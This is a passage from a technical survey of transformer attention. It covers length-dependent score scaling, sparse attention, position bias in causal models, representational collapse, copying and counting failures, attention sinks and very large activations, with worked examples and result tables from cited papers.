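Several practical systems already scale attention scores with length. Chen and colleagues list Qwen and SWAN-GPT, which use a factor proportional to log n, and YaRN, whose factor they give as (log n)². In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) instead trained a 162-million-parameter language model with a separate learnable factor for every length up to 1,024 tokens. After training, the factors closely followed a logarithmic curve.

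Nakanishi's method, SSMax, multiplies each score by s ln n, where n is the number of tokens and s is a learned number for each head. As the text grows, a token that scores more than 1/s above all others receives nearly all the weight. If all scores lie within a range narrower than 1/s, the weights still disperse. If s is 0.145, for example, the factor is 1 at 1,000 tokens. Among 100,000 tokens, a token that scores 10 above the others receives 99% of the weight, compared with 18% without SSMax. A token that scores only 4 above the others receives 5% among 1,000 tokens and less than 1% among 100,000.

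In Nakanishi's experiments, models trained with SSMax on sequences of 1,024 tokens kept their prediction error low and retrieved planted facts reasonably well in sequences up to about ten times as long. Switching to SSMax for the last eighth of training gave much of the benefit. Adding SSMax only after training made a model worse on short texts.

### Attention with exact zeros

Another remedy is to replace softmax with a function called α-entmax, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, studied its effect on long inputs. For scores zᵢ, the weights are

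pᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

The threshold τ makes the weights sum to one, and as α approaches 1 the function becomes softmax. With α = 1.5, the value used in the experiments, a token that scores at least 2 above all others receives the entire weight at any context length. The token with an advantage of 10 would therefore keep 100% of the weight among 100,000 tokens.

Attention can still disperse if many irrelevant tokens score close to the top, because they all pass the threshold and share the weight. A fixed rule may also discard relevant tokens as the context grows, because the range of random scores widens with their number. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore developed ASEntmax, which adds a scaling factor that each head computes from the token and the context length. This factor can rise or fall as the context grows.

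They trained small models on synthetic tasks with 64 tokens, and language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. In the associative recall task, the model must return the values stored under given keys, and in reversal, it must output the input in reverse order. In the needle tests, it must retrieve a short item hidden in a long text. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Recall, 65,536 tokens | Reversal, 256 tokens | Easy needle test, 16K tokens | Harder needle test, 8K tokens |
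|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| SSMax | 26.7 | 0.0 | 75.2 | 14.8 |
| α-entmax | 9.3 | 28.5 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| ASEntmax | 95.3 | 96.4 | 97.4 | 25.4 |

Combining scaling with exact zeros worked better than using either alone. Fixed sparsity did worse than either on recall. Keeping only the 32 highest-scoring tokens gave 6.2% at 256 tokens, where softmax was still at 100%. The best method also depends on the task. When the models had to copy 4,096 tokens, SSMax reached 95.8%, ASEntmax 86.6% and softmax 85.5%. On sorting, every method failed completely at 512 tokens.

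On scientific papers of 16K tokens, α-entmax predicted the text better than softmax, with a perplexity of 10.1 compared with 12.7, but both almost always failed the easy needle retrieval test at that length.

Other changes to attention do not necessarily prevent dispersion. *SEMA* (2025) argues that differential attention, which subtracts one softmax attention matrix from another, still disperses. It also argues that linear attention, which replaces the exponential with a simpler function, disperses faster than softmax. Veličković and colleagues had suggested avoiding dispersion with a different kind of linear attention, in which the weights are not normalized.

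### Failures that dispersion does not explain

Accuracy with softmax attention on the reversal task fell from 100% at 64 tokens to zero at 128. Dispersion can hardly be the cause, because a head that gives one token 99% of its weight among 64 still gives it 98% among 128. The models probably failed to handle positions that were absent from training. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that SSMax improved performance on longer texts with almost all the position encodings tested, but that a better encoding helped with or without SSMax.

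In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found that transformers can lose their ability to handle longer texts as training continues. Weight decay, a standard method that shrinks a model's weights throughout training, made this decline faster and more severe. Dropout, which randomly sets some entries to zero during training, reduced the decline, but only worked well when applied after normalization and just before the next linear map.

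SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, received further training on texts of 4K tokens. Its layers with position encodings attended only within a 4K window, while its layers without them attended to the whole text. Without dropout, the model never passed the easy needle test at 8K tokens. With correctly placed dropout, it scored 100% at every length up to 256K. Both versions used ordinary softmax.

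Dispersion therefore did not prevent retrieval even at 64 times the training length. The formula for w helps explain why, since a head that gives one token 99% of its weight among 4K tokens still gives it 61% among 256K. Dropout helped less on RULER, a broader set of long-text tasks, where the model trained with it scored 74.1 at 4K tokens and 25.5 at 32K. Dropout also lowered the score at the 4K training length, where the model without it scored 83.5.

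Mamba2, a recurrent network without softmax attention, showed a similar failure. A version with 1.3 billion parameters scored 100% on the easy needle test at 8K tokens but zero at 16K. Further training with dropout restored the score to 100%.

Vasylenko and colleagues then combined dropout with length-dependent scaling of attention scores in SmolLM3 models trained with a context length of 8K tokens. They tested how well the models learned a task from many examples in the context. With their best form of dropout, scaling raised the task score from 58.3 to 62.5 at 8K tokens and from 68.0 to 76.2 at 512K. The larger gain at 512K would be expected if dispersion were limiting the model there, although most of the improvement from failing to working at all came from dropout.

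## Influence of early and late tokens in causal attention

A causal language model predicts the next token from the last layer's vector at the last position, so any information it uses from earlier in the text has to reach that vector. An attention head can carry a token's content there in one step, or several layers can relay it through other positions. Researchers have used these routes to explain why models miscopy and miscount long sequences, and why they fail to use facts in the middle of a prompt.

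### Adding up the paths

Suppose three tokens pass through attention layers with a causal mask, uniform attention weights and no residual connection, and the value weights leave vectors unchanged. In each layer, token 1 keeps its vector, token 2 gets the average of the first two vectors, and token 3 gets the average of all three. After one layer, each token contributes a third of token 3's vector.

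Over two layers, token 1's content can reach position 3 along three paths. It can stay at position 1 and then move to position 3, with a weight of 1 × 1/3. It can go through position 2, with a weight of 1/2 × 1/3. Or it can move to position 3 immediately and stay there, with a weight of 1/3 × 1/3. The total is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9 = 11/18. Token 3's content cannot move backwards, so its only path is to stay at position 3, with a weight of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Token 2 supplies the remaining 5/18.

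A residual connection adds paths that skip attention. In the last three columns of the table, each new vector is half the old vector and half the attention average, so position 3 keeps 2/3 of its own content per layer instead of 1/3. The entries are percentages of the vector at position 3.

| Layers | Token 1, no residual | Token 2, no residual | Token 3, no residual | Token 1, half residual | Token 2, half residual | Token 3, half residual |
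|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 17 | 17 | 67 |
| 2 | 61 | 28 | 11 | 32 | 24 | 44 |
| 3 | 79 | 18 | 4 | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| 10 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 90 | 8 | 2 |

With the residual connection, the middle token has the least influence after two or three layers. By ten layers, the first token dominates in both cases. It attends only to itself, so its content stays undiluted, while every later position keeps mixing in content from earlier ones.

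### Over-squashing as low sensitivity

The shares in the table are also sensitivities: after two layers without a residual connection, changing token 1 by one unit changes the output at position 3 by 11/18. Graph researchers use the same quantity to measure over-squashing, in which a node becomes insensitive to another because too much information has to pass through a fixed-size vector or a few edges. Lee gives a bound by Topping and colleagues for two nodes i and s that are exactly r steps apart:

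|∂hᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ / ∂xₛ| ≤ (αβ)ʳ (Aʳ)ᵢₛ

Here α and β limit how much the network's functions can magnify a change, and the last factor is the sum over paths. In a tree where each node averages three others, a node five steps away contributes 1/243. A single edge between two dense groups can create a similar bottleneck over a short distance. Unlike oversmoothing, over-squashing can leave vectors different from one another but unresponsive to particular inputs.

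Under full causal attention, the last token is one step from every earlier token, so distance alone creates no bottleneck. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, derived a corresponding bound for transformers:

‖∂yₙ / ∂xᵢ‖ ≤ C × the sum, over all paths from i to n, of the product of the weights ā along the path

The weight ā for a step is the attention weight divided by a normalization constant, plus 1 if the token stays in place. The added 1 accounts for the residual connection. C bounds the effect of the MLPs and normalization. Barbero and colleagues prove that with infinitely many layers, only the first token still has any influence, under assumptions that reduce the network to the half-residual average in the table.

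The bound treats attention weights as fixed, so it omits a token's influence through queries and keys, as Hankemeier and Schilling (2026) point out in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*. In their formula for one layer, an earlier token's influence through its key is also proportional to its attention weight, so a token with almost no weight has little influence through its key or its value.

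Derivatives, however, describe only the effect of tiny changes. Among 100,000 tokens with equal scores, each gets 0.001% of a head's weight, but if one is replaced with a token that scores 10 higher, the new token gets 18%, as calculated earlier. A model can therefore be insensitive to small changes in a filler token but respond strongly if a relevant fact replaces it.

### Representational collapse and rounding

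Barbero and colleagues' other theorem compares a text of n tokens with the same text plus one repeat of its last token. As n grows, the final vectors of the two texts become arbitrarily close, provided that token vectors stay bounded and the effect of position encodings fades to zero with distance.

Because of attention dispersion, adding one token to a long text hardly changes the attention weights, so the attention averages for the two texts are nearly equal. The residual connection does not separate them because both texts end in the same token. The two vectors therefore enter the next layer almost equal, and the same argument applies there. If the texts ended in different tokens, the residual connection could keep their vectors apart.

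The condition on position encodings matters because the extra token moves every earlier token one step further from the end. If distant positions still affected the scores, this shift could keep the averages from converging. Most current models use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. Barbero and colleagues based their assumption on early claims that RoPE's effect decays with distance, but they acknowledge later evidence that it does not always decay. In their tests of a single untrained layer, the vectors converged with all four treatments of position they tried.

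Rounding can make such close vectors identical. If a head with uniform attention averages n values, all ones except for a final zero, the result is 1 − 1/n. Repeating the zero changes it to 1 − 2/(n + 1). In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the numbers just below 1 are 1/256 apart, so both averages round to 1 once n reaches about 1,000. With 32-bit numbers, this happens only at about 67 million tokens.

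Whether the information is lost also depends on how the network encodes it. If the head wrote the share of zeros into an otherwise empty coordinate, the two values would be 1/n and almost 2/n. Floating-point formats preserve relative differences between small numbers, so these values would stay distinct in much longer sequences. The theorem shows that the vectors converge, but it doesn't give the length at which a trained model confuses them.

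Barbero and colleagues measured this in Gemma 7B by comparing its last-layer vectors for sequences of ones that differed in length by one digit. The difference between the vectors approached the limit of numerical precision at about 50 digits. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

### Copying and counting in 2024

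Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5, Google's leading model at the time, for the last digit of a long run of ones followed by a zero. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one" instead of "zero". Finding a zero at the start of the run was much easier, as the path argument predicts. Results also improved when the digits alternated between one and zero, and when the prompt included a hint that the answer might not be a one.

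These tests do not match the theorem exactly. In the main version, the question followed the sequence, so the zero was not the last token of the prompt. The model still failed when the sequence came last, although the order affected its accuracy. The hint's success suggests that the model could often recover the digit when the prompt directed its attention differently.

In the counting tests, Gemini 1.5 had to add a series of ones, count the ones in two kinds of sequence, and count how often a word appeared in a sentence. Its errors grew quickly as the inputs got longer, even when it worked step by step. Its most common answer was 100, which suggests that it was estimating rather than counting.

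Softmax adds to this difficulty because it turns totals into proportions. Without a causal mask or position encodings, the sequences 10 and 1100 give each token the same attention average, since both are half ones and half zeros. Masks and position encodings can provide the missing information, but the model has to learn to use them for counting.

### Theories of position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour some positions in a text regardless of their content. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that in causal networks made only of attention layers, the total path weight from the first token tends to 1 with depth, provided that the weights stay bounded. The left half of the three-token table shows this trend.

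Position encodings that give more weight to nearby tokens work against this drift. With an ALiBi penalty of m per token of distance, Wu and colleagues found that total influence after t layers peaks at a distance of about t/(eᵐ − 1). For m = 0.5 and 24 layers, the peak is 37 tokens back, even though each layer gives the most weight to the nearest tokens. The peak is further back in deeper networks. RoPE's bias toward nearby tokens is much weaker.

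Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, added residual connections and calculated the profile for uniform attention, which approximates an untrained model. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of a long text. After H attention layers without residual connections, its influence on the last position, relative to an equal share, is

(ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

With residual connections, each path passes through attention in only some of the layers, so the profile is a weighted average of this formula over the number of layers used. Paths that skip attention every time carry only the last token's own content. For 24 layers, the formula gives these values:

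| Quantity | No residual | 50% residual | 90% residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence 1% into the text, relative to an equal share | 0.00000007 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Influence at the middle, relative to an equal share | 8 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.0001 | 0.46 |
| Influence just before the last token, relative to an equal share | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.21 |
| Last token's weight from paths that skip attention | 0 | 0.00000006 | 0.08 |

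Chowdhury describes the middle as a "factorial dead zone", but only the column without residual connections has values that small. With a 90% residual share, a token in the middle keeps almost half of an equal share of influence. Influence falls throughout the text and then jumps at the last token, so the profile is not a smooth U.

Chowdhury compared the theory with an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model reading 2,048 tokens. The model's ranking of positions by sensitivity matched the formula's with a correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, so RoPE cannot be the only source of the bias. Training changed the bias considerably, spreading the peak at the end over the last 10–15% of the text, adding spikes at document boundaries, and raising the ratio of highest to lowest sensitivity from about 100 to about 1,000.

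Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested a similar theory on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured how much attention contributes in each layer instead of assuming a fixed residual share. They then compared the predicted profile with how sensitive the model's prediction was to each token, using 256-token texts from three sources.

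The average distance between prediction and measurement, as a fraction of the text's length, was 0.62 without residual connections and 0.60 with a fixed half share. With the measured shares, the distance fell to 0.09, and the profiles were often U-shaped. The poor result for a half share fits the table above, where even that much mixing leaves the later part of the text with almost no influence. Attention in trained models evidently changes the stream much less per layer than a half share assumes.

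Herasimchyk and colleagues also prove when the first token completely dominates at infinite depth. If λₜ is attention's share in layer t, and the weights and position effects stay bounded, this happens exactly when the sum of all λₜ is infinite. If the residual stream grows in proportion to depth, λₜ falls roughly as 1/t. The sum is then infinite but reaches only about 4.2 after 36 layers, so under the theorem later tokens can still have considerable influence in a network of that depth.

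### Facts in the middle of a prompt

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that language models used facts in the middle of a prompt less reliably than facts near either end. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), accuracy fell by more than 30% when the relevant facts were in the middle, on tasks such as answering questions from several documents. The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3.

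The theories with residual connections predict a similar shape for influence, but not how much accuracy should fall. Chowdhury leaves the link between influence and retrieval accuracy open, as do Herasimchyk and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' experiments with small networks suggest another explanation. The networks' accuracy was U-shaped only when the training data placed answers mainly at the beginning and end, and not when answers were spread evenly over the training texts.

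The effect persists on some tasks. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a school mathematics problem among filler text with solutions, in prompts of about 8,000 tokens. With the problem in the middle, a Qwen model solved 4% of the problems, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi k2.5 40%. Repeating the problem in the middle left the Qwen model at 4% but raised MiMo-v2-Flash to 70% and Kimi k2.5 to 92%. Adding the copy at the end instead brought all nine models within four percentage points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, two of four models still fell 10 to 12 points short of that accuracy.

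The low influence of tokens in the middle could explain these results. But the models may also have treated the last problem or solution as the one that mattered, and a copy at the end would also remove the ambiguity about which one to use.

Other tasks show no dip in the middle. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) asked Claude for facts identified by a unique combination of drug, target and assay, and found no loss of accuracy in the middle of prompts that filled up to 97.5% of the model's context window. *MGAL* (2026) found the lowest accuracy in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models were best at choosing a missing sentence when it belonged in the middle. It attributes this peak to superficial clues, such as repeated words. The architecture may create a bias, but it does not determine accuracy, since the same kind of network can show a dip, a peak or neither.

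Long prompts also remain difficult for reasons other than position. On *CorpusQA* (2026), which requires analysis across a whole collection of documents, GPT-5 scored 82 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80 with 128,000 tokens. With a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51. Such questions need many facts, so small error rates in finding each one can add up. Limited training on very long texts and attention dispersion could also contribute.

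Although accuracy is low when the answer is in the middle of a prompt, *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) warns against cutting the middle to shorten the prompt, because doing so removes any answer there.

### Copying in 2026

Language models can now largely copy random text but still struggle with repetitive text. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying strings of two symbols, about 130 to 4,000 tokens long. All three failed on a substantial fraction of the strings, and accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models copied random letters almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on long runs of one letter, either stopping early or writing far too many.

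This contrast makes length alone an unlikely cause. Wen and colleagues propose that models copy by matching, an idea from earlier research on attention heads. The model finds the place in the source that resembles what it has just written and copies the token that follows. A few letters are enough to identify that place in a random string, but in a repetitive string they match many places.

The test strings were built by repeating blocks of 4 to 10 symbols to a length of 1,000 symbols, then changing some symbols at random. All three models copied the strings less accurately when more blocks stayed intact. Representational collapse also predicts trouble with long runs of one token, but the theorem does not cover these repeating patterns, while ambiguous matches explain the trouble in both cases.

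Changing the position encoding can remove the problem. In an ordinary prompt, the distance from a source token to its copy depends on the length of the string. Wen and colleagues gave each token a row and a column, with a new row after every line break, so that source and copy are in the same column. A one-layer model trained this way made no errors copying strings up to 1,000 times longer than those in training.

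Guo and colleagues addressed the problem by rotating the value vectors according to position. RoPE changes only attention weights, and moving weight between identical tokens leaves their average unchanged. With rotated value vectors, a head can return its distance from a marker at the start of the text. The model stores the remainders of that distance after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. A distance of 17 gives 2, 3, 6 and 4, and no other distance below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 gives the same four remainders. Small trained models copied almost perfectly up to about that length, and their accuracy on random and moderately repetitive strings then dropped sharply.

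Guo and colleagues also prove that some other transformers cannot copy long runs correctly, however wide they are. If a computer adds ones in bfloat16, the running total stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Further repetitions can then leave the prediction exactly the same. The proof covers models without position encodings and some versions of ALiBi, but not RoPE. With 32-bit addition, the total would not stop until about 16.8 million, so this rounding probably does not explain failures at a few thousand tokens.

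### Counting in 2026

Language models can count accurately only up to a limit, which varies between models. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one leading model counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few slips, and then failed abruptly. Another counted up to 89 copies of the letter "a" when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs. The separator changes how the text splits into tokens and how familiar it is from training, so the limit cannot depend only on the number of items.

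Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. A linear decoder recovered the number of repeated words almost perfectly from every layer, even when the model answered incorrectly. An MLP about 85–93% of the way through the network replaced the count with a fixed wrong answer, and disabling it changed that answer. Tokenization did not account for the errors.

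The vectors still contained the count, so representational collapse did not cause these failures. The decoder may have relied on the position of the last word, but that position would also have been enough for a correct answer. The result does not rule out collapse in longer lists or larger models.

Models can avoid some of these limits by working in smaller steps or using tools. Reasoning models in the counting study used 100 to 10,000 times as many tokens as other models with similar limits. A short program counts exactly if it receives the original text, but Barbero and colleagues point out that a model often has to copy its input into the tool. If the model copies too many or too few repeated characters, the program will return the wrong count for the original text.

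## Attention sinks and gates that limit mixing

In trained language models, the attention sink is usually the first token, which is often a marker for the beginning of the text. Many heads put most of their attention on it, but it usually adds very little to later positions because its value vector is small. A head that attends mostly to it therefore mixes hardly any content between tokens.

### How a head switches itself off

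A head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant to it. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens whose value vectors are (0, 0.1), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The first token always scores 5 and the third always scores 0. The second scores 10 when it is relevant and 0 otherwise.

| Case | Weight on the first token | Head's output | Length of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant token | 0.987 | (0.03, 0.13) | 0.13 |
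| Second token relevant | 0.007 | (3.97, 0.00) | 3.97 |
| No relevant token, first token removed | – | (2, 2) | 2.83 |

In the first case, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In the second, it copies the relevant token. Without the first token, the head has to average two irrelevant ones.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head like this in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. Of all the tokens in the text, the start marker has the value vector with the smallest norm and the apostrophe has the one with the largest.

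The first token can attract attention even though its key is short too. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) attributes this to its key pointing in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

A head that uses a sink to keep its output near zero needs the sink's value vector to be small. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention weight and the output has norm at most δ, the sink's value vector has norm at most (δ + εV)/(1 − ε), where V is the largest norm of any value vector. With 95% of the weight on the sink, δ = 0.1 and V = 4, this limit is about 0.32.

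Some sinks have value vectors of ordinary length. Fesser and colleagues found these mostly in the deeper layers of DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, while sinks with small value vectors were concentrated in the early and middle layers. A head that uses a sink with an ordinary value vector adds nearly the same vector to many tokens, which leaves the differences between them almost unchanged.

Attention dispersion affects sinks as well. A score advantage of 5 gives the first token 98.7% of the weight among three tokens but only 13% among 1,000, so a head needs a larger advantage to stay switched off in a longer text.

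### The over-mixing hypothesis

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because deep models processing long texts would otherwise mix their tokens too much. They extend the path-sum bound on a token's influence to layers with several heads. Weight on the sink is unavailable for paths between other tokens, so if every head gives the sink 80% of its weight, a path that passes through attention three times keeps only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the weight it would have without the sink. They therefore expected sinks to be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

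One test of whether sinks limit the spread of information changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and compared Gemma 7B's vectors before and after. With the start marker in place, the change had a limited effect on other tokens. Without the marker, it spread much further and the attention maps became smoother. In a second test, on sums of increasing length, the last-layer vectors stayed further from their mean when the marker was present, and the gap grew with prompt length.

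These tests show that the marker limits mixing in Gemma 7B, but removing it may also damage the model in other ways. Barbero and colleagues removed the marker from one of the small models they had trained with it always in first position. The share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to 0.05%, and the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker to a similar degree, the test compares a working model with one that predicts text poorly. The test also doesn't divide the distance from the mean by the length of the vectors, so longer vectors could account for part of that difference.

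A model trained without the marker at the start of each text still formed sinks on whatever token came first, in 65% of its heads. It reached a loss of 2.70.

### Context length and model size

To test the prediction about context length, Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on five billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became more common with longer texts, until their frequency levelled off. All the models reached similar losses.

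They tested the prediction about size on the Llama 3.1 family, counting the heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. The share was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model (32 layers), 73% in the 70-billion one (80 layers) and 78% in the 405-billion one (126 layers). This trend fits the hypothesis, but the larger models also have more heads per layer, and more of those heads may have nothing to contribute to a given text.

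Larger experiments complicate the result on context length. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They varied the positions at which they computed the training loss, which changed how much context the models had for the predictions they were trained on.

| Positions included in the loss | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
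|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |

The maximum length made little difference, but sinks became rare when the model was trained only on predictions with a long context. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough for the prediction. Long contexts alone do not explain the need for sinks, because the last two models should then have had at least as many as the others. The two studies agree better than they appear to, because the clearest contrast in the smaller models was between 128 tokens and longer texts, and the shortest setting here was 256 tokens.

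### Whether denser attention smooths more

The hypothesis also assumes that tokens would become more alike if heads spread their attention more widely. Value weights can reverse this effect, as the growth factors of Dovonon and colleagues showed. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, tested the assumption for a single attention step with a residual connection and normalization. They compared attention matrices of the form

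(1 − λ)I + λU

where I makes each token attend only to itself and U spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Raising λ from 0 to 1 makes attention denser without changing anything else.

Their theorem gives conditions on the value weights under which denser attention raises or lowers the average cosine similarity. If the combined value and output matrix W multiplies every vector by h, denser attention raises the similarity when h is positive and lowers it when h is between −β and 0. Here β is the ratio of the stream vectors' length to the length of their normalized copies.

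Súkeník and colleagues then used the actual weights and token vectors of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B, and found that in most heads the tokens became more similar as attention became more uniform. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than removing the start marker, because it does not require running a damaged model. But it covers one attention step at a time, so it does not show how much smoothing would remain after the MLPs and later layers.

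Heads could also avoid mixing by having each token attend only to itself. Súkeník and colleagues find that this pattern is common, but they prove that sinks need smaller weights than it does in a wide range of cases. Weight decay favours small weights, which may be why heads more often limit mixing by attending to the first token.

### Sinks as gates

A simpler explanation is that a head sometimes has nothing useful to add, and softmax does not let it assign zero weight to everything. Fesser and colleagues trained a single attention head to return zero for some random inputs and reproduce the others. In every run they tested, the head learned a sink with a near-zero value vector rather than spreading its attention over values that cancel one another, which would also have worked. The network had only one layer, so the sink could not have been preventing mixing from building up across layers.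 *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this explanation theoretically for tasks in which a head must respond only to a trigger.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that such a sink acts as a gate. If the sink's value vector is zero and it receives a weight s, the head's output is

(1 − s) × the attention average over all other tokens

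In the three-token example, when neither of the other two tokens is relevant, they average (2, 2) and 1 − s is 0.013, so the gate reduces their contribution to (0.03, 0.03). The rest of the output in the table comes from the first token's small value vector.

Fu and colleagues measured how active each head is by averaging 1 − s. In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads were consistently active and many others contributed little. They found the same imbalance in gpt-oss-20b, whose softmax has a learned extra term, and in Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which has explicit gates. They call this unequal use of heads "head collapse", which is different from tokens becoming alike.

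The imbalance in head activity grew during training before levelling off. Fu and colleagues regarded it as wasted capacity and added a training penalty that evens out the heads' average activity, which improved models with 0.6 to 2 billion parameters. This suggests that the usual pattern of inactive heads isn't the best one, but it doesn't refute the over-mixing hypothesis, because the penalty still allows every head to be mostly closed if their average activity is similar.

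The gate account, which describes how a sink reduces a head's output, is compatible with the over-mixing hypothesis, which gives one reason a smaller output might help. A head may also reduce its output because the text contains nothing it has learned to use, whether or not the tokens are at risk of becoming too similar.

### Very large activations

In many language models, the first token's stream vector also contains a few numbers that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. Sun and colleagues found that in several Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks add these large values, the residual connections carry them through the middle layers, and blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the MLP in layer 7 adds them and the MLPs in layers 35 and 36 remove them.

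The first token is especially suited to this because it attends only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In all seven models tested, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced these large activations when placed first.

Normalization then makes the first token a convenient sink. It divides the token's vector by its size, which the few huge coordinates determine, so all the other coordinates become tiny. The result is almost the same vector in every text. A head can therefore learn a key that its queries reliably match.

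However, sinks can form without large activations. Sun and colleagues trained a model that added a normalization after each block and applied the normalization before attention only to queries and keys. Compared with the standard model, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46% to 42%. Perplexity went from 10.1 to 10.0.

### Compression in the middle layers

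Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connect large activations to an apparent loss of variety among token vectors in the middle layers. They measured the entropy of the squared singular values:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, with pₖ = σₖ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

Low entropy means a few directions account for most of the matrix's squared size. Like stable rank, this entropy depends little on weak directions.

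Six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters were run on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. When the first token's vector grew to thousands of times its earlier length, entropy dropped and most heads began to attend to the first token. In each model, this happened at the same layer regardless of the text. Changes in the vector's length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the share of heads with a sink.

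The link with entropy follows from a theorem. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α their average alignment with the first, between 0 and 1. Then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The proof measures how far the matrix extends in the direction of the first token's vector. That token contributes M, and the others contribute αR. If M is much larger than R, one direction must dominate, even if α is zero.

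Suppose 1,000 ordinary tokens have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1. Adding a first token whose vector has length 1,000 and is perpendicular to all the others changes the measures as follows.

| Measure | Ordinary tokens only | With the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 9.97 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Effective rank | 1,000 | 63 |
| Stable rank | 1,000 | 1.001 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0 | 0 |

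The ordinary tokens are exactly as different from one another as before, yet entropy falls almost to zero. In the middle layers of real models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the bound nearly matched the measured entropy and that αR was small compared with M. So one very long vector causes most of the measured compression. This does not prove that the other tokens stay distinct, because while that vector is present, the entropy hardly changes when they do. Removing the first token before computing the entropy would give a fairer test.

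The long vector also has little direct effect on the other tokens. Layers normalize each token separately, so its length does not shrink the other tokens' vectors, and attention passes on little of its content because its value vector is small. The first token does lose detail, because after normalization the large activations hide most of what distinguishes one first token from another. This loss is unimportant if the first token is a start marker.

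To test whether the large activations cause the compression and the attention sinks, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's addition to the start token in Llama 3 8B. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 on their scale instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. In other models, they report that sinks sometimes remained after the compression disappeared. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that their models formed sinks without very large activations.

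Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the pattern as useful. They propose that early layers mix information widely, middle layers compress it while sinks limit further mixing, and late layers refine it to predict the next token. Linear classifiers worked best when trained on vectors from between 25% and 75% of the way through the network. On 32 tasks that use vectors to represent texts, the middle layers performed 10–20% better than the early and late ones. But next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer.

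These results are evidence against severe harmful smoothing in the middle layers, since the information needed for classification is still easy to extract there. They don't show that the drop in entropy makes the vectors more useful, because the middle layers might represent meaning well for other reasons, and the same low entropy would appear if only the first token's vector changed.

### Replacing the sink with a gate

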